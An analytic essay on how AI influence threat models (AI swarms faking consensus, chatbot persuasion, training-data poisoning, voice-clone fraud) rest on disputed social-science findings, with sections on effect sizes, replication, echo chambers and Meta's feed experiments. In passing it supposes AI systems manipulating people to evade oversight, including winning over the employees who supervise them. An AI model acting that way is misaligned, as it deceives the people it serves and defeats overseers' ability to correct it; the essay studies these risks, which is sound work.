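# How much AI threat models depend on contested findings from social psychology

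## Threat models, effect sizes and replication

A threat model describes how a harm would come about, including who or what would cause it, by which steps, to whom, and with what result. The term comes from computer security, where engineers work out how an attacker could get into a system before anyone tries. Researchers now write threat models for artificial intelligence too, and many concern people's beliefs. They describe AI systems manipulating voters, or flooding public debate with so much false material that people can no longer tell what is known.

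These threat models rest partly on claims about AI, such as the claim that a language model can write convincing text cheaply. They also rest on claims about people: that their feeds show them mostly content they agree with, that they believe falsehoods easily, that they follow apparent majorities, that tailored messages persuade them best, and that corrections backfire. Researchers in social psychology and neighbouring fields developed most of these ideas about people before today's AI systems existed, and still dispute several of them. If one of the claims turns out to be weak, the damage to a threat model depends on the claim's role in the argument and on in what way it is weak.

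### An influence campaign in five steps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modelling as a process for finding vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipating how someone could exploit or misuse it. But in an influence campaign, the AI system may work exactly as its makers intended, and the vulnerability that matters is in the audience. A threat model of such a campaign therefore needs some theory of how audiences behave, which it draws from social science.

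Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, listed four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an effect on the target. Capable models are now easy to get, so most of the uncertainty is now about distribution and effect.

A real campaign shows what those two involve. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), a report on a group of accounts it had banned. The operators, probably in China, had used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for rising household electricity costs. Fake accounts then posted the material on X beside links to genuine news stories. For a campaign like this to do harm, roughly five things have to happen:

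1. Content reaches people. The posts have to get beyond the campaign's own accounts and in front of real Americans. One of the operators' work reports went through Facebook's groups, hashtags, advertising tools and recommendation systems with this in mind.
2. People believe it. Readers come to think that data centres are why their bills went up, or grow surer of it.
3. It spreads or looks popular. Readers pass the posts on, or the fake accounts reply to one another until the view seems common.
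4. Correction fails. A newspaper explains what drives the bills, or OpenAI exposes the accounts, and readers keep the belief anyway.
5. Behaviour changes. Residents turn out against a planned data centre, or vote differently.

The actual campaign seems to have failed to reach many people. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported little evidence that it, or a second campaign OpenAI exposed with it, got much attention outside its own amplification network, but added that outside attention is an imperfect measure of impact. One failed campaign is also weak evidence of what a better-run operation could do. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

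The conclusion depends on some of the five steps more than others. A premise is necessary to a threat model if the conclusion no longer follows without it. Reach is necessary in nearly every version, because a post can't persuade people who never see it. Failed correction is not necessary if the posts peak two days before an election, when no correction could arrive in time. Even belief can be unnecessary, because a legislator who mistakes a pile of fake comments for public anger may change a vote although no citizen has changed their mind.

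The evidence for the steps comes from several disciplines. Communication researchers and computer scientists study what feeds show people. Cognitive psychologists study how people judge whether a statement is true, and social psychologists study conformity and compliance. Political scientists run many of the experiments on campaign messages and voting. So even a serious scandal in social psychology does not necessarily discredit the evidence for the whole chain.

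### How large an effect is

Suppose researchers show the campaign's posts to one randomly chosen group and nothing to another, then ask everyone how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that data centres are pushing up household bills. The group that saw nothing averages 50, and the group that saw the posts averages 55. Whether five points is a lot depends on how much people's answers differ to begin with, usually measured by the standard deviation (SD). When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average.

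If the SD in this experiment is 25 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 SD. Psychologists call this ratio Cohen's *d*. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) defines it as the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Readers can use it to compare a result from a 100-point scale with one from a seven-point scale.

The other common measure is the correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. It expresses how well one variable predicts another, here how well seeing the posts predicts agreement. With two groups of equal size, *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so a difference of 0.2 SD (*d* = 0.2) corresponds to an *r* of about .10.

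Neither number means much to most people, so it helps to count heads. Call everyone who answers above 50 a supporter. On a bell curve, 50 out of every 100 people who saw nothing are supporters, against 58 out of every 100 who saw the posts. That is a difference of 8 percentage points. Funder and Ozer describe a quicker method: assume that half of all participants end up with each outcome, multiply *r* by 100, halve it and add 50. An *r* of .10 then gives 55 supporters in 100 with the posts and 45 without. (The gap is ten people instead of eight because the shortcut treats agreement as a plain yes or no from the start.)

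A report that a message "moved opinion by five points" may mean either that the average rating rose by five points on a scale or that five more people in every hundred took the message's side. The effect of a 0.2 SD shift also depends on how many people already hold the view. If 10 in 100 hold it, the number rises to about 14. If 1 in 100 holds it, the number rises to about 1.7, which is a small gain in people but makes the group about two-thirds larger.

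The statistician Jacob Cohen's conventions treat an *r* of .10 as small, .30 as medium and .50 as large, though Funder and Ozer report that he came to regret proposing them. They prefer to compare effects with familiar ones. Antihistamines relieve a runny nose with an *r* of about .11, and ibuprofen and similar drugs relieve pain with an *r* of about .14. More credible communicators are more persuasive, with an *r* of about .10. Funder and Ozer argue that an effect of that size hardly matters on a single occasion but may matter over many, and that a reported *r* of .40 or more is probably a gross overestimate.

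Primbs and colleagues (2022) warn that arguments about small effects adding up over many occasions can become a blanket excuse for calling any small effect important, and they recommend judging effects relative to others. This warning applies directly to influence campaigns. A small effect per post becomes a large one only if the effects accumulate. They might instead fade between posts or be countered by an opposing campaign, so researchers have to measure whether they accumulate.

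### Averages and the vulnerable few

An average shift of one point on the 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved by one point, or that five people in 100 moved by 20 points and the rest did not move. Readers cannot tell which happened if an experiment reports only the average.

The average effect is often what matters in a threat model about a close election. But a small average effect does little to rule out a threat model in which a chatbot talks a handful of users into violence. Such people are hard to detect in a study. If they make up 5% of a sample, the estimate of the effect on them is about four and a half times less precise than the estimate for the whole sample, even if the researchers know in advance whom to look for. A study's failure to find them is therefore weak reassurance, but a threat model that relies on them still needs evidence that they exist.

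Average effects also depend on who is included. Many field experiments report an intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including people it never reached. If one in ten people assigned to see a campaign's posts sees them, and those people shift by 0.2 SD, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.02 SD. That is the right figure for judging the campaign's effect on a population, but it understates the posts' effect on the people who see them.

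### Why published effects run large

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. "Detect" normally means finding a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that if the posts did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time. As Funder and Ozer point out, once the sample size is fixed, this threshold amounts to a minimum effect size.

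If the true effect of the posts is 0.2 SD and a study puts 30 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.52 SD to count as significant. The study therefore has only about a 12% chance of detecting the effect, and when it does, it reports an effect at least two and a half times the true size. An 80% chance of detection would require almost 400 people in each group.

If a hundred teams run the small version of the study and journals print only the significant results, readers will see about a dozen papers, each reporting an effect of half a standard deviation or more, and none of the other results. This is publication bias, the distortion that arises when positive results are published more often than null ones. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) examined every outcome they could identify in 200 papers and found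 that 89.6% of the 3,066 outcomes were significant. The average published effect in social psychology is an *r* of .21, and Funder and Ozer think publication bias has very likely inflated it.

Researchers can inflate a result without hiding any studies, often in good faith, by dropping awkward participants, picking the outcome measure that worked, or collecting data until the result is statistically significant. Even honest analysts often get different results from the same data. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes a project in which at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 SD of the original result. The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record and date their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis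 before they see the data. Readers can then check whether the published analysis matches the plan. Preregistration does not fix a study that is too small or too artificial.

A replication tests an earlier finding again on new data, using the same or a closely similar method. The Center for Open Science distinguishes it from reproducibility, which means repeating the same analysis on the same data, and from robustness, which means trying other reasonable analyses on those data. Reproducibility and robustness checks can expose a mistake or a fragile analysis, but they don't use a new sample, so they can't show directly whether the original result was due to chance in who took part.

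### Three ways a finding can be weak

When critics say that a finding "didn't hold up", they may mean any of three things, with quite different consequences for a threat model.

The finding may fail to replicate, meaning that a large, careful new test finds no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. This happened to about half the papers that Tyner and colleagues retested. A step that relied on the finding then loses that support. The step may still be true, because other evidence may support it and replications can also go wrong. Tyner and colleagues mention false negatives, poor designs, and differences from the original study that seemed unimportant at first.

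A finding may also replicate but turn out much smaller. In the same project, the median *r* fell from .25 in the original studies to .10 in the replications. By Funder and Ozer's shortcut, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 25 people in 100 to 10. A step that depends on such a finding still works, but on a smaller scale, and whether the harm remains serious depends on things like how many people the campaign reaches and how close the election is. The word "replicated" can obscure this drop, because the most common test of success requires only a significant result in the original direction. "Failed" can mislead too, because researchers usually choose a sample large enough to detect the effect as first published and may well miss a true effect a third of that size.

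Finally, a finding may replicate but not carry over to the setting that the threat model describes. In a typical persuasion experiment, paid participants read a message to the end and answer questions straight afterwards. A voter might half-read the same message between two other posts, hear the opposite from a colleague, and vote three months later. More laboratory replications can't show whether the finding holds for that voter. That requires a test in the setting that matters, or one close to it, and Bengio and colleagues list research under realistic conditions among the gaps in the evidence on AI influence. The mismatch can make an effect look either larger or smaller than it would be in practice. An experiment with a printed leaflet, for example, may understate what an AI system can do in an hour of conversation, so there is as much reason to doubt a reassuring result from the wrong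 setting as an alarming one.

It can be hard to tell whether a finding has failed to replicate or failed to carry over to new conditions. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of whichever country the participants live in. If the team uses the current president and finds nothing, one reader may conclude that the original result was a fluke, and another that it was true of Obama but does not extend to other presidents. To find out which reader is right, the team would have to run the study with both Obama and the current president.

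## The social-science claims that AI threat models use

Many findings about human behaviour appear in writing about AI and public opinion, some only as background or to make a scenario vivid. A claim is a necessary premise if the conclusion no longer follows without it.

How much a threat model relies on a contested finding depends on its exact conclusion. The claim that AI personas will change how people vote by faking a majority fails if nobody follows apparent majorities, but the claim that AI personas will drive some politicians out of public life doesn't. Authors also tend to state social-science claims more strongly than their arguments require, so it's worth checking whether a weaker version would be enough.

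A claim that isn't necessary may still affect how much harm results. If tailored messages change three minds for every two that a generic message changes, a campaign that can't tailor its messages still works, but loses a third of its effect.

### Swarms that fake a consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most detailed recent threat models. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and political scientists. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to spot because they mostly repeated rigid scripts. With a swarm, a single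 operator could run thousands of personas and keep whichever messages got the best response.

Their example of an earlier campaign is one that had little measurable success. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't attribute this entirely to technical shortcomings, and they note that the agency also wanted to sow distrust. But they still think the case shows the limits of human-run operations, which cost a lot, move slowly and can't test many variants, and that AI can help overcome those limits. This argument depends on the assumption that more people would have changed their minds if the campaign had reached them with better material. If the audience was just hard to persuade, a cheaper and faster campaign would mainly produce more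 posts without changing many more minds.

The main pathway starts with echo chambers, where people mostly encounter views like their own. A swarm plants the same story in many of these communities and likes its own posts, so the story seems to have majority support on both sides of politics. Citizens then update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence", and the operator can steer public debate almost invisibly.

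This argument doesn't depend on echo chambers, because a swarm can also fake a majority in a mixed forum. Completely sealed echo chambers would even hinder the swarm, since their members couldn't see the other side appearing to agree unless the swarm planted fake opponents among them. Echo chambers mostly help the operator by making like-minded people easier to find and address.

The claim about peer norms is different. A fake majority can change people's opinions only if they care what the majority seems to think. But the pathway works as long as apparent agreement influences them somewhat, even if evidence influences them more. An experiment showing that people give evidence more weight than peer opinion would contradict the paper's claim, though the threat model would still hold with a smaller effect.

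A related argument about collective knowledge also depends on social proof, the tendency to take other people's apparent opinions or actions as a reason for one's own. A crowd's combined judgment can beat that of experts, but only if people judge independently. Someone who sees a thousand personas run by one operator repeat a claim may count them as a thousand separate sources, overrate the claim and pass it on. This harms the public's ability to work out what is true, whether or not opinions move in the direction the operator wanted.

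Schroeder and colleagues also describe agents that fit misleading information to each community's language, culture and emotions, until different groups live in different realities. This pathway depends on a swarm being able to tell different groups different stories, which is a claim about what the technology can do. The idea also assumes that a tailored story persuades better than a generic one, but the pathway doesn't need this as long as each group believes a fair amount of what it receives. Schroeder and colleagues add that such stories can spread from person to person by social contagion, beyond the accounts the swarm contacts directly. Without contagion, the harm is limited to the swarm's own audience, which might be small or very large.

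The article presents all these pathways as conditional, but the conditions it states are mostly about platforms. It says the harms are more likely where recommendation systems, advertising markets and moderation reward coordinated messaging. The sentence about citizens and peer norms has no such qualification, and neither it nor the sentence about echo chambers has a citation in the main article. The missing citations may reflect the format more than a lack of evidence, since the article is a short policy piece with only 15 references. But readers can't tell from it which psychological findings the authors had in mind, or how strong they think those findings are.

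The argument does not rely on the claim that corrections backfire. The proposed defences assume roughly the opposite. They include labels on suspicious posts, openly marked counter-messages, and "prebunking", which means warning people about manipulation before they encounter it. If such measures never worked, the threat would be worse, but the argument that it exists would be the same.

### Harms that don't require persuasion

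Some of the other pathways in the same article could do damage even if no citizen ever came to believe a false story.

In one threat model, thousands of AI personas harass a journalist, academic or politician, adjusting to how the target responds, while the campaign looks like spontaneous public anger. The target may have withdrawn from public life by the time monitoring teams work out what is going on. The scenario's only claim about people is that heavy abuse drives some targets out of public life.

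Another is the contamination of training data, sometimes called "LLM grooming" after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. Operators flood the web with text, hoping that AI companies will train new models on it. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of domains. Few people visit these sites, and they are awkward to read, which suggests that they are meant mainly for the software that gathers text for AI models. Nobody has to read the original articles, so echo chambers and social proof are irrelevant. But for the material to misinform citizens, some of them have to believe a chatbot that repeats it.

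Once people realise that much of what they read online may come from AI, they may trust platforms and one another less and retreat into private groups. Some operators might welcome exposure, because it also spreads confusion.

The fake consensus works because people are trusting, so evidence that they are hard to fool would weaken that pathway. The same evidence would not reduce the distrust in this last pathway, which works because people are suspicious, and might make it more likely. People can be gullible towards one source and suspicious of another, and different people may react differently. But anyone who adds up the risks from swarms should explain how the public can be very trusting in one pathway and very suspicious in the next.

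### Persuasion by conversation

In their chapter on influence and manipulation, Bengio and colleagues pay more attention to conversations between a person and an AI system, without fake crowds. They distinguish manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument, but concede that researchers disagree about the boundary. The harms they list include fraud, the spread of extremist views, psychological dependence on chatbots and falling trust in information. They also mention that AI systems might manipulate people to evade human oversight.

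Bengio and colleagues' argument requires that what AI systems tell people can change their beliefs and behaviour outside the laboratory. They cite experiments on AI systems to support this premise, so they rely less on older social psychology than the swarm paper does. They say personalisation, or fitting a message to what is known about its recipient, might increase the effect, but they call the evidence mixed, with some studies finding a gain of about 3 percentage points and others little or nothing. Their argument doesn't change much if personalisation adds nothing.

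The arguments for doubting that the harm will be large rely more on general claims about people. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Changing one's mind wrongly has worse consequences in real life than in an experiment. And if people hear several competing views, no single source may have much influence. This last reason doesn't apply to people in echo chambers, so it depends on how widespread echo chambers are, which made little difference to the case for fake consensus. The other two reasons would still stand without it.

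An earlier threat model, *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), relies on little social science, but Barnes was still worried about AI persuasion. Barnes wrote it before ChatGPT existed and was sceptical about much of the popular alarm. Barnes thought that the impact of persuasion on social media was probably overblown, that political canvassing had small effects if any, and that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers.

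Barnes worried that AI companions could spend as many hours in personal conversation as the user wanted, far more than human persuaders can. In one scenario, a company builds a persona for a particular person, who has an even chance of forming an emotional bond with it after some months. The persona then affects that person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it chooses which opinions it promotes. Barnes gave a 30% chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but described the estimate as "very made-up".

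This scenario assumes that partners strongly influence each other's views, which Barnes considered likely but hard to get data on, and that an AI system could play a similar role. It doesn't depend on short messages persuading anyone. Echo chambers are a possible result of the scenario. People afraid of being manipulated by someone else's AI might let themselves and their children see only material that fits their ideology, and in the extreme case society would split into isolated ideological groups. Barnes was describing how echo chambers might form, so finding that few people live in them today wouldn't refute this.

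Some conclusions about manipulation don't depend on how persuadable people are. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs when someone tries to get around another person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person with a belief or decision that is bad for them. By this definition, manipulation always does process harm, even if it fails. The size of its effects therefore matters for predicting whether AI manipulation will change an election, but not for objecting to it on the ground of process harm alone.

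### What regulators and AI companies track

Harmful manipulation is now an official category of risk in the European Union. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those who sign must always assess four specified risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

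The chapter defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", aimed at large populations or at "high-stakes decision-makers". The two uses of "or" make this definition hard to undermine. It would still include persuasion and deception if personalised messages turned out to work no better than others, and decision-makers if large populations turned out to be hard to influence.

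The European Commission also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data. Developers would therefore still have to assess manipulation even if a psychological finding failed to replicate. But they also have to model how each risk could come about, and to do that they must choose which claims about people to rely on.

Google added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, making severe harm more likely. Google calls this threshold exploratory. The definition does not include feeds, majorities or contagion. The necessary premise is that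 conversation with a model can change what people do enough, and in important enough settings, to cause severe harm.

Google relies on a general claim about society when it decides how well to protect such a model from theft. It recommends less security than for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research, partly because manipulation would cause harm more slowly and partly because it considers "social defenses" against large-scale misuse viable. If warnings, corrections and public awareness achieved little, Google would lose the second reason for its recommendation, and the threat itself would look worse.

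The first version of OpenAI's safety framework included a "Critical" threshold for persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the definition, which a model would meet if its content could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against their interests. Most threat models require far less persuasive power than that, since a few percent of voters can decide a close election.

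OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer includes persuasion as a category. The company now reserves the framework for severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and decided that persuasion didn't fit the criteria. It added that many of the problems require solutions from society as a whole. Mowshowitz replied that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. The decision doesn't show that AI persuades badly, since a model could change many votes without causing damage of that kind.

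Harmful manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The document lists influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI has defined risk levels for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

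Monitoring makes some of the psychological questions less urgent. OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the data-centre campaign without knowing whether it had changed any reader's mind. It would still need to know how well such campaigns work to decide how much to spend on monitoring. Its rules may soon change again. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after a model came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

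### One official, or a few victims

The EU's definition mentions "high-stakes decision-makers", which suggests a threat model that hardly depends on research into mass persuasion. Suppose someone uses an AI system to pose as a trusted expert and talk an official into approving a contract or ignoring a warning. What matters is whether this official can be persuaded or deceived and has the power to act alone, not whether voters in general follow majorities or share what they read.

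An operator who can try several people may succeed even if the chance with each one is low. If the chance is 5% for each of 20 officials, the chance of succeeding with at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This assumes the attempts are independent, but the first official to notice something odd might warn the others. An AI system that tried to win over one of the employees supervising it would also have several people to try, and those employees might also warn each other.

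Fraud works in a similar way, with more victims and less at stake in each case. Criminals can use AI to imitate the voice of someone's relative and ask for money. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Far fewer would send money, but a fraudster doesn't need many. If a fraudster calls 10,000 people and fools one in 500, there are 20 victims, even though the average effect on the 10,000 is close to zero.

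AI fraud works on anyone who believes the call, whether or not isolated people are easier to fool. People often imagine the victim as lonely, with nobody to ask for a second opinion. If isolated people are easier to fool, fraudsters can choose better targets. But that claim is necessary only for the conclusion that AI fraud will harm isolated people most.

These threat models avoid most of the disputed social psychology and depend instead on practical conditions. The operator has to reach the official, and colleagues have to miss the deception. Fraudsters have to get money past a bank's checks.

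### Which claims each threat model depends on

In the table below, "no" means that the threat model's conclusion still holds without the claim, though the harm may be smaller. Every row also assumes that the AI-made material reaches its target, whether a voter, an official or a company collecting training data. None of the threat models needs echo chambers, tailored messages or social contagion. Social proof is necessary only where the harm comes from a fake crowd. The claim that appears most often is simply that at least some people believe or act on what an AI system tells them.

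| Threat model | Claim about people | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A swarm changes opinions by faking a consensus | Echo chambers enclose people | No |
| | People follow apparent majorities | Yes, but a weak tendency is enough |
| A swarm damages collective judgment | People treat repeated views as independent evidence | Yes |
| A swarm gives each group a different reality | People believe much of the false material they see | Yes |
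| | Tailored messages persuade better | No |
| | False stories spread from person to person | No |
| A swarm harasses public figures into silence | Heavy abuse makes some targets withdraw | Yes |
| Operators contaminate AI training data to misinform the public | People believe chatbots that repeat the material | Yes |
| Awareness of AI fakes destroys trust | People become suspicious of genuine speech too | Yes |
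| | People believe falsehoods easily | No |
| A chatbot manipulates its users on a large scale | Conversation changes beliefs and behaviour outside the laboratory | Yes |
| | Personalisation increases the effect | No |
| An AI companion steers its user's opinions | Close, lasting relationships strongly influence opinions | Yes |
| | Short messages from strangers persuade | No |
| An AI system persuades one official | This official can be persuaded or deceived | Yes |
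| | Messages shift the average voter | No |
| Criminals use AI for fraud | A small share of people fall for it | Yes |
| | Isolated people are easier to fool | No |

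## Filter bubbles, echo chambers and feed algorithms

On the large platforms, a ranking algorithm usually determines which posts each person sees first, including any from an influence campaign. Many people believe these algorithms also show users mostly opinions they already hold. The threat models above don't depend on that belief, but if it is true, a campaign's audience will seldom see anyone dispute its claims.

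The activist Eli Pariser named the filter bubble in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Search engines and social media sites were increasingly personalising what they showed, and Pariser feared this would create "a unique universe of information for each of us". People would see more and more of what they liked and stop seeing the rest. Companies would make these choices for commercial reasons, without users actively choosing, and society would lose much of its common ground.

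People often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" as synonyms. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a 2022 literature review from Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, distinguishes them by cause. Anyone who gets news only from one political side is in an echo chamber, even if the cause is their own choice to buy one party's newspapers. The term "filter bubble" applies when an algorithm has narrowed the news they see.

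Pariser's thesis can support a threat model only if algorithms narrow what people see, the narrowing changes their attitudes, and the change lasts. Researchers have studied exposure for well over a decade and have measured attitudes in a handful of large experiments, but they have hardly tested whether any change lasts.

### What people see

The Reuters Institute defines an echo chamber strictly, as an enclosed media space that amplifies messages and insulates them from rebuttal. To find out whether someone is in one, a researcher has to look at everything that person reads and watches, because a member of a highly partisan Twitter community may still watch the BBC news every evening.

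By this standard, few people are in echo chambers. British studies put between 6% and 8% of the public in politically partisan online news echo chambers. A 2020 survey in seven countries counted people who used only news sources with left-leaning audiences, or only sources with right-leaning ones. They made up about 5% of people in most of the countries and exceeded 10% only in the United States. Tracked browsing data from the 2019 British election showed 2% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters in like-minded echo chambers. Far more people, about a quarter of British internet users, read no online news in a typical week.

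The Reuters Institute also found that people who reach news through search engines and social media generally see slightly more varied news than they would choose for themselves, the opposite of what Pariser predicted. This is less surprising given how little news most people seek out. The median person in Britain uses two offline news sources a week and one online, so a single shared link to another outlet can double the online total. But these studies mostly count news outlets, and most of a social media feed isn't news, so a feed could show someone a second newspaper and still be full of one-sided jokes and comments.

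Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, found support for both sides of the argument in the same data. They analysed three months of browsing records from 2013 for about 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. They scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. Among the most popular outlets, scores ranged from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for Newsmax. They defined a reader's position as the typical score of the outlets that reader visited, and segregation as the typical distance between the positions of two randomly chosen readers (formally, √2 times the standard deviation of readers' positions).

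For opinion pieces, segregation was 0.13 when readers went straight to a news site, 0.17 when they came through social media and 0.20 when they came through a search engine. For ordinary reporting, the figures were nearly the same, at 0.11, 0.12 and 0.12. Social media and search were therefore associated with a wider political gap, but also with more exposure to articles from the other side.

An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a left-leaning reader always goes directly to the site of an outlet that scores 0.45, and a right-leaning reader does the same with one that scores 0.55. They are 0.10 apart and never see anything from the other side. On social media, nine in ten of the links posted by the left-leaning reader's friends go to an outlet at 0.35, and the tenth goes to one at 0.60. That reader's average drops to 0.375. If the right-leaning reader's feed is the mirror image, that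 reader's average rises to 0.625. The gap has more than doubled to 0.25, although both readers now see something from the other side.

Even with social media and search, less than 5% of the partisan articles that non-centrists read came from the other side. Flaxman and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gap came from algorithms, from having like-minded friends, and from readers' own choices of what to click. They also found that about three-quarters of the reading was ordinary reporting on sites that people visited directly, which limited the effect of any algorithm. That share may well have changed since 2013.

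Differences in how researchers measure echo chambers also explain much of the disagreement in the wider literature. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* and counted 76 that supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support. The majority in favour doesn't settle the matter, because the studies did not all address the same question.

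Most studies that find echo chambers analyse networks on a single platform. Researchers collect likes, follows or retweets, link users who interact, and use software to find clusters. If the people in a cluster share a political outlook, the researchers call it an echo chamber. Surveys more often ask people about everything they read and watch, and tend not to find echo chambers. Even two networks on the same platform can give different results. One study of Catalan politicians on Twitter found separate camps in the network of relations between them but not in the network of retweets. These networks show whom people interact with, so they can miss opposing posts that people read but don't repost.

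Hartmann and colleagues also suspect publication bias, which would inflate their count of 76. They use "echo chamber" to cover Pariser's filter bubbles as well, so we can't tell from the count whether algorithms created the clusters or users did by choosing whom to follow.

Clusters of like-minded users on a platform can help an influence campaign find its audience, but whether those people also hear a rebuttal depends on what other media they use.

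The most direct way to isolate the algorithm's effect is to compare what the same people see with and without it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this in 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic feed and the first 100 in their chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. It made both groups' feeds more conservative, so Democrats saw slightly more of the other side than they would have without it. Posts by political activists came closer to Pariser's prediction, because the algorithm gave the biggest boost to activists on the user's own side.

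### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Before the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a team of outside academics run experiments on its users with its own researchers. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the team recruited participants in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds. The team predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation, both on political issues and in people's feelings about the other party (affective polarisation).

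*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months while others kept the usual algorithm. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so Facebook's algorithm had been reducing users' exposure to those posts. The chronological feed did not significantly change issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

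Other experiments in the collaboration changed different parts of the feed. The Niskanen Center podcast episode *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, with Andrew Guess, covers two of them. One reduced how much users saw from politically like-minded sources, and the other reduced reshared posts. Neither changed political attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements from users' feeds for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates. The experiment with like-minded sources is the closest test of Pariser's thesis, because it made feeds less one-sided while keeping the algorithm on.

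These null results deserve the same scrutiny as alarming ones. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects could cancel out. For example, more untrustworthy content might shift attitudes one way while less incivility shifts them back. The researchers also changed only individual users' feeds, not the rest of the platform. If ranking algorithms polarise people by rewarding politicians and journalists for writing angrier posts, users with a chronological feed still read those posts, and the experiment would not detect that effect.

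### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had changed Facebook's algorithm during the chronological-feed experiment. Around the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group used the ordinary algorithm, so the experiment's baseline changed partway through. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, but hadn't reported the emergency changes.

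Using another Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during the period when the emergency measures could have had an effect. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. As a rough calculation, if the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was about 59. If the emergency measures had cut that figure by 24%, it would normally have been about 78, which is 22% lower than the chronological feed's share instead of 41%.

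That correction is probably too large. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and Bagchi and colleagues dated the start of the shift in news views to election day, 3 November, so nearly half of the experiment came before the shift. The two teams also measured untrustworthiness differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets.

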